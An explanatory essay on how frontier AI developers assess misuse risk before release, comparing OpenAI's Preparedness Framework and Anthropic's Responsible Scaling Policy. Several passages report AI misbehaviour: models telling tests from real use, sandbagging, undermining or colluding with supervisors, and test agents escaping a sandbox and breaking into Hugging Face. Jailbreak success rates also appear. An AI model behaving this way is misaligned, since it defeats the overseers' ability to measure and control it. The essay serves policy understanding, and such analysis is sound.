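# How frontier AI developers assess misuse before release, and what their frameworks leave out

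## What a frontier safety framework is and how it leads to a release decision

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks in these policies include models acting against their instructions and misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm.

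Developers test for misuse before release because they do not choose each skill that a general-purpose model acquires. A model that helps a student rescue a failed laboratory experiment, or an engineer find a flaw in a program, may give the same help to someone with worse intentions, and the developer can learn how much it helps only by testing it. Waiting for accidents is a poor substitute for testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that industries such as aviation learned safety incrementally from accidents, while some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Amodei has an interest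 in that view, but testing has already changed how companies release models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### From a list of dangers to a release

The companies' procedures differ in detail but share an outline, which an invented example can illustrate. Every year, the organisers of a town's treasure hunt bury a prize and publish a page of ciphers and riddles, and people spend weeks walking the streets to solve them. A small local company is about to release a chatbot and fears that a stranger could use it to win in a weekend without leaving home.

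The company begins by choosing its risk areas. It lists the hunt, but not copied homework or bad recipes, because nobody can put the prize back once someone digs it up, and because the company can see how a chatbot would lead to that. Real developers choose risks in a similar way but set a much higher bar for harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Harms that are already common, such as sexual images made without consent, get less attention.

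The next step is the threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, what steps they would take, and where a model would help. In the hunt, a newcomer with no experience of puzzles must break the ciphers, match the riddles to landmarks, work out the spot and dig. The chatbot could help with everything except the digging, so the testers know what to measure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It quotes Google DeepMind's version of this reasoning, in which the company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to complete one.

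The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. It sets the threshold at the point where a newcomer with the chatbot is at least three times as likely to find the prize in a weekend as a newcomer with a search engine and the town library. Few real thresholds are so exact. Anthropic's has referred to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible enough for a young science. Stelling and colleagues observe, however, that words like "severe" and "acceptable" come without measurable conditions, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

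The testers first give twenty newcomers a search engine and a library card, and two find the prize. They give another twenty the chatbot as well, and three find it. With groups this small, that difference is not meaningful, so the chatbot appears harmless. But it had no map, and it declined half the questions because its makers had trained it not to spoil puzzles. The testers therefore build a variant that does not decline, connect it to a map, give it longer to work on each answer and write better prompts. With this variant, eleven of another twenty newcomers find the prize.

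Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and in the example it accounts for nearly the whole result. OpenAI aims to test at the highest system settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after the test. The model can also distort the measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

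In the town example, the result is easy to compare with the threshold because eleven is more than five times two and the company's limit was three times. Real developers seldom have such a direct measure. They test on proxies, such as questions about laboratory work or attacks on simulated networks, and someone has to judge what the scores mean for the threat model. The companies that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 did so as a precaution, based on this kind of uncertain evidence.

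Once its chatbot crosses the threshold, the town's company adds safeguards. It trains the chatbot to refuse questions about the hunt more firmly, adds a classifier (a separate program that flags disguised versions of those questions) and gives the map only to the organisers' accounts. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), groups the safeguards available to real developers by where they act. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or change the model's behaviour in later training. Once the model is finished, they can monitor its use and control access to it. Every safeguard misses some misuse, so developers combine several in the hope that one will stop what another misses.

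The risk that remains after that is the residual risk. The company repeats its trial with the version of the chatbot that customers will get, and two newcomers in twenty succeed, the same as with the library alone. It also hires puzzle champions to trick the chatbot, and they get useful help in two attempts out of a hundred. These results leave open whether a determined cheat would keep trying and whether the company would notice in time. Many frameworks call for a written answer to questions like these, sometimes as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

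The developer then chooses among options that include releasing the model, asking for more evidence, strengthening the safeguards, restricting who gets access and holding the model back. The town's company releases the chatbot and limits the map to organisers. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a public release by six weeks and limited its own employees' use of the model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei explained that the company's misuse classifiers had not reached the standard that more capable models require, and left open a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Who makes the decision varies. At OpenAI an internal advisory group recommends and the company's leadership decides, but Stelling and colleagues could not establish from most of the frameworks they read who has the final word or a veto.

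Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The town's company publishes its trial results but leaves out the prompts that worked. Real developers also withhold details, sometimes to avoid instructing attackers and sometimes to protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

### Without safeguards, and as sold

Eleven in twenty newcomers found the prize with the stripped-down chatbot, and two in twenty found it with the finished product. The first figure measures what the model can do, and the second measures what an ordinary customer can get out of it.

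In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on the model with and without its safeguards. It would use the results from the unprotected version to decide how tightly to guard the model against theft and which safeguards to build, and those from the protected version to judge how much risk remained. A developer that tested only the protected version could mistake a refusal for an inability, and would then discover the capability only after someone got past the refusals or stole the model's parameters. If it tested only the unprotected version, it would not know whether its safeguards work. Removing safeguards also makes testing more hazardous, as OpenAI found in 2026 when models in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment.

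*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the commercial testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt to extract help with chemical weapons gets past a finished product's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about fifty tries on Astra or about twelve on Neon. Monitoring that closes suspicious accounts would cut such a series short. Neither percentage measures how useful the extracted answer would be to an attacker, which the tests on the unprotected model assess.

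### Uplift and marginal risk

The comparison with the library group measures uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available. In the town, uplift was 45 percentage points, from two newcomers in twenty to eleven in twenty. The figure depends on what counts as "other means". For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as the technology advances.

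Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools, including other AI models, already allow. Suppose a rival's chatbot is on sale in the town and lets eight newcomers in twenty find the prize. Against that baseline, the company's unprotected model adds 15 points instead of 45. A reasonable argument for counting this way is that withholding help anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody and burdens honest users. But the baseline rises with every release. If five companies in turn each add 15 points to a starting rate of 10%, the last model brings newcomers to 85%, yet each company can truthfully report a modest increase. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way. Publishing both overall and marginal risk is a partial remedy. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has been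 committed since February 2026 to assessing both in regular public reports.

### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The British government soon took it up under the name "responsible capability scaling". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one and be prepared to pause if those measures were not ready. OpenAI published its first framework on 18 December 2023. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, had signed a common set of voluntary promises. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit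 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below the company's own threshold.

Four more companies joined later. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to a November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that six of the twenty signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had none, and that IBM and Samsung had published documents of another kind. California and the European Union have since based legal duties on these policies. The twelve frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues assessed them on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was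 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic. The study graded written commitments, not conduct, and low scores are unsurprising when the comparison is with industries that have decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 54%, which suggests that the field's youth explains only part of the gap. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

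### The unit of assessment

The unit of assessment is what a test result describes: one model, one product, or a set of models and tools that a person uses together. At Seoul, the companies promised to assess "their frontier models or systems" and to consider the context of use. OpenAI applies its procedure to each new frontier model and to any agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) that substantially advances what such systems can do. It also reassesses an existing model when a change in how people can use it, such as the release of its parameters, makes the earlier reports out of date. A single model may therefore need several assessments. In all these cases, the developer is assessing its own models or systems.

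A person who wants to misuse AI can use models from more than one developer. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful answers by breaking a request into smaller steps. Different models can take different steps. The town's chatbot refuses to discuss the hunt, but it will solve any cipher that someone presents as a pastime. Another company sells a program that recognises street corners from a description and has no information about the hunt. Each company tested its own product on newcomers and found no cause for concern, but someone who copies the deciphered riddles from the chatbot into the other program may still work out where to dig by Sunday. The trial with the library cards could not have revealed this, because it compared people who had one chatbot with people who had none.

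In practice, the second model might add a great deal, or nothing that the stronger model could not do alone. It is therefore unclear whether we can infer anything about several models used together from a result about one.

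## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, its current rules for judging a model, on 15 April 2025. The first version planned to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed" and examines each safeguard more closely instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed online critique, explains that a guarded model scores well on such tests because it usually refuses dangerous questions asked directly, but a determined attacker will try a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising requests that gets past the refusals.

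### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tests its major releases for a risk only if the risk meets five criteria. It must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from the model's ability to the harm. It must be measurable, so that tests can track how close models are to enabling it. It must be severe by OpenAI's definition. It must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of person could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy once it begins.

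Biologists can describe the steps a novice would need to take to produce a known pathogen and write test questions about them. An outbreak could kill thousands and could not be undone. By contrast, a wave of AI-written junk mail is plausible and easy to measure, but it would not kill anyone, and mail providers would have time to adapt.

OpenAI concluded that three kinds of capability meet all five criteria and calls them Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Self-improvement is a concern less because of misuse than because capabilities could grow faster than the company can detect and control new risks. Within the first category, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical threats too.

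Five more capabilities are Research Categories. OpenAI believes they could contribute to severe harm, but it either cannot yet measure them rigorously or worries about them mainly because they would weaken its protections against the tracked risks:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing worse in a safety test than in real use
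- autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and gaining resources without human help
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that supervise it
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and it lists only a "potential response" to each. Nuclear weapons are in this group even though few harms are more severe. OpenAI says that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that material and equipment are hard to get. A capability can therefore get less regular testing because it is hard to measure, not only because it is less dangerous. OpenAI tracked persuasion in version 1 but later removed it from the framework entirely.

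### The High and Critical thresholds

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, while one that reaches Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training enough help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
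| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or carries out new attack strategies from a general goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

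OpenAI's obligations at the High threshold depend on the category. For biology and chemistry, it must protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access. For cybersecurity, before large-scale use inside the company, it must also guard against the model acting on its own. For self-improvement, it only has to protect the model against theft. OpenAI's staff could therefore work with a model rated High for biology before its misuse safeguards were ready, as long as it was protected against theft.

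At the Critical threshold, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Safeguards added only at public release would come too late, because someone could already have stolen the model or misused it from inside the company, or the model itself could have caused harm. OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards. It committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had done so, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

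The thresholds are open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology does not distinguish between helping 0.01% of novices to create a threat and helping all of them. The cybersecurity threshold depends on automation, but a model might make human hackers far more dangerous before it could automate their work. OpenAI has reduced this cybersecurity problem by being cautious about the rating. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores in practice hacking contests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and that the company now plans as though each new model could reach High. This allows OpenAI to prepare safeguards early, but it does not make the threshold any clearer.

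### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first assesses a model's biological capabilities with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations because it can repeat them for every release. The tests cover five stages in creating a biological threat, from forming the idea to releasing the agent, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results, with any reasons to doubt them, in a Capabilities Report.

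The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model, or an assessment by outside evaluators. The scores alone don't settle the decision, because the group also considers how reliable the tests were.

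If the model has reached High, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list how this particular release could lead to severe harm, match each route with safeguards, present evidence that the safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument about misuse. The first is that users cannot get the dangerous help at all, which testers might check by measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes. The second is that monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much harm, which OpenAI could check by measuring how quickly it fixes a newly discovered jailbreak or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. The third is that only trustworthy people have access. Each plausible known route to severe harm needs at least one of these arguments.

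The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. They can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

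OpenAI's framework allocates authority more clearly than most, but it gives the advisory group little independence. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that neither the group nor the board would successfully oppose the company's leaders. That is a judgement about people, so the policy's text can't confirm or refute it. Of the bodies the policy names, only the board can overrule the chief executive.

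Version 2 gives outsiders a smaller role than the first version did. OpenAI originally promised that qualified independent parties would audit its results. It now arranges outside testing if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. According to the critique, the new wording is weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. OpenAI still commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for a major release, though it may omit details to protect safety or trade secrets. Employees can request a summary of the results and report suspected violations.

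All these people apply the standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As noted in the critique, that phrase could fit any level of danger, because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be. The framework gives readers no way to judge whether the 1.4% success rate that Gray Swan measured for attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra is low enough.

A related objection is that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but a decision to release depends on an upper bound. The critique suggests a safety buffer to allow for the improvement that better prompts and tools might bring after the test. If a model scored just below the warning level and past experience suggested that better tools would add ten points, OpenAI would treat it as having reached that level. Version 2 has no such buffer, although OpenAI's later practice of preparing for a High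 cybersecurity rating serves a similar purpose.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The best-known clause in version 2 lets OpenAI change its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

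OpenAI reasons that if a rival releases a model without safeguards, the risk rises for everyone and OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve less. The company says the last condition is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety".

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly, and recalled accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly cut the time for safety reviews. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, approves of the clause, though it doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards above a rival's. It argues that a public promise to explain a change is better than none, and that the clause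 might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

Most of the restraint has to come from the condition on overall risk, because it is easy to stay more protective than a developer with almost no safeguards. OpenAI assesses overall risk itself, and the rising baseline that Stelling and colleagues warned about could make its own contribution to that risk look small.

Because the 2021 baseline for biology is fixed, a rival's release can change how much protection a High model gets but not its High rating. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has not promised to announce this routine comparison publicly. A competitor's model could therefore influence a release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

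### The August 2026 statement and the missing successor

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's test agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. On 18 August, sixteen months after publishing version 2 of the framework, the company called for a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), one that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

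The new measures apply before release. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Its monitoring had previously concentrated on models in use inside the company and on the most advanced training runs. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimated that this monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

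Under version 2, most safeguards for a High model become mandatory only when OpenAI deploys it, so a model could be dangerous during testing, before many of them apply. Only a Critical rating clearly extended the safeguards to all of development, and OpenAI had written no standard for that rating. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI had therefore reached the Critical level before publishing the revision it had expected to complete first.

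In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI itself said that it would "evolve" the framework. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3, and there is none among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on its news page, OpenAI's *Safety*. The closest thing to a successor is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which explains how the company currently protects models during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI did not present it as a new version of the framework. Version 2 therefore seems to remain in force, alongside newer measures described in separate OpenAI posts.

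### The dispute over the preparedness team

In 2023, OpenAI created a Preparedness team to lead the technical work behind the framework. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among existing groups.

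Calcalistech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relays that report, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the reorganisation would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One unnamed source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site The Next Web. In an update on 18 August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported the spokesperson as saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story by then.

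In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether a team still connects them. The formal procedure does not depend on the answer, because in version 2 OpenAI gives no task to the Preparedness team by name and assigns the decisions to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The answer could matter more in practice. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI says that all three areas report to Jain, but a shared manager may not replace a group of specialists who study the results together.

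### One model and its tools

OpenAI assesses more than a model's answers in a chat window. Its testers equip the model with scaffolds, software that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. The biological tests examine whether a model can give useful information and whether it can work with outside tools, such as online ordering systems. The Critical thresholds for both misuse categories refer explicitly to models with tools or equipment.

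OpenAI is less demanding about related models. An updated version, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, needs a new assessment if its abilities have grown unexpectedly and significantly. If the original model was below High, a model derived from it usually needs no additional safeguards. This avoids repetitive testing and is reasonable as long as each model is used alone. But the rule gives OpenAI no reason to examine what someone could do with the original and derived models together.

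The framework mentions models working together only in its passages about models that act against their instructions. OpenAI considers that a model might collude with the models that supervise it, and that a misaligned model might use "another model's capabilities". For human misuse, OpenAI considers what an attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate model", the single model it is preparing to release. It uses other companies' models as a point of comparison, considering whether they already make a harm more likely, but does not consider what an attacker could gain by using one of them together with OpenAI's own.

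The framework would still allow a combined test. The Safety Advisory Group can request any activity as part of a deep dive, and a misuse plan that relies on two companies' models could count as one of the "plausible known vectors" that safeguards must address. OpenAI's monitoring may also detect a person who splits a dangerous task across many requests to its own models, since it covers overall patterns of use as well as individual messages, but it would not cover requests that the person sends to another company. If an attacker got half of a plan from each company, OpenAI could follow every required step of its framework and assess only the half that came from its own model.

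## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to put matching safeguards in place if a model's abilities passed a certain level, and not to train or release the model without them. Since February 2026, it has instead promised to publish its plans, explain every few months why it thinks the remaining risk is justified, and let outsiders check some of its reasoning.

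### AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic calls its original promises if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards that became stricter with each level. In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left the higher levels largely open because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

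ASL-3 combines a Deployment Standard against misuse with a Security Standard against theft of the model's weights (its learned parameters). In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the four layers it planned for deployment. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the customer, classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, slower programs would examine conversations afterwards, and staff would repair the defences when someone found a new jailbreak. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. That month it also narrowed the Security Standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards was much greater than the danger from the few employees able to steal a model.

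The first version also required Anthropic to repeat its tests at least every three months and to leave a safety margin, so that the tests would give warning before a model trained with six times the effective computing power could cross a threshold. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. It judged that these lapses had not made its models meaningfully less safe.

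Version 2.0, released in October 2024, doubled the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin because the science could not support such a precise figure. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had therefore begun to rely less on measurements and more on arguments well before version 3.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

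Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. One of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company applied the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

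Governments had also acted slowly on safety, and Anthropic said they now put competitiveness and economic growth first. It also doubted that one company could meet the requirements of the higher levels, citing a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". The policy presents the change as a response to a collective action problem: the overall risk depends on many developers, and if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

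Ambiguous evidence is a good reason to replace test scores with reasoned arguments, but a company could still promise to pause whenever it cannot make such an argument. The case for dropping that promise depends instead on competition and on the difficulty of meeting the higher levels.

### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

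| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons: AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that neither the company's products nor a stolen model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
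| Novel chemical and biological weapons: AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them | Extend such protections to the likeliest routes to these weapons, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded, expert teams, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: AI could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how the company monitors them | Argue strongly that AI will not carry out such sabotage |
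| Automated research: AI could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, improve testing and obtain external review | Argue strongly that even top-tier states and the company's own insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons. It makes no such prediction for novel ones, and it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. The table does not include cyberattacks, which Anthropic assesses under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

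Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, many with target dates. It grades its progress openly but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an automated system met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But finding jailbreaks is easier than preventing them, and less than two months later Anthropic delayed a model because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. In the October Roadmap, Anthropic also promised a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

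In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes three situations:

- If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their protection and delay until it does.
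- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

OpenAI's clause on rivals allows it to relax safeguards when another company is careless. Anthropic's appendix instead commits it to more caution when it is ahead or when others are careful. But both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, so crossing a weapons threshold alone would not trigger them.

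Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. The April revisions made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and gave more power over external review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created to keep the company to its mission. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and refined the automated-research threshold again. Version 3.4 appears to be current, since *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in mid-November the policy page showed nothing dated later than August.

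### Risk Reports and external review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whereas a system card accompanies a particular release. The report covers every model that was public on a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with some unreleased models. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

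In each report the company must describe its threat models, the evidence about each AI model's abilities and behaviour, and how well its safeguards work. It must then assess the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review what has changed since the last report, including any safeguards it did not maintain as described. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and make the resulting decisions about development and release.

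External reviewers receive a nearly complete private version of the report and publish their own assessment of its reasoning, its conclusions and the company's redactions. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic must obtain a review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from properly judging its conclusions. The Trust can request one at any time. Without such a request, even a heavily redacted argument about biological weapons needs no outside review unless the report covers a model past that threshold.

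### Whether firm limits became judgements

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a case "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. Mowshowitz now takes these policies seriously but not literally, and expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

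The threshold for novel weapons gives some support to that prediction. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since May, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been harder to conclude that the models fell below the threshold under the earlier February wording.

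Anthropic says the new wording better describes the threat it has in mind. Helping a team work faster does differ from replacing a specialist the team could never recruit. The revision also made one condition easier to meet, since the weapon now need only threaten damage comparable to COVID-19, not far beyond it. Still, the change reduces what Anthropic must explain, because it has to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets the much stricter industry standard only after it crosses a threshold.

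Anthropic's broader defence is that the old limits already depended on judgement, because tests could not show when a model had crossed them, and that the new policy exposes that judgement to criticism. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He credits the company with disclosing alarming facts when it did not have to, and thinks it has made good decisions about releases so far. Anthropic still pauses, as it did in November. That is good evidence that its present leaders are willing to stop, but a firm if-then commitment would also bind leaders who were less willing.

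### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The report addresses the four threats in the table above, two of which concern misuse (known and novel chemical and biological weapons). Anthropic can no longer argue that its models lack the knowledge to help with known weapons, so its case for low risk depends heavily on safeguards. The most important new evidence was that one of these safeguards had failed for eleven months.

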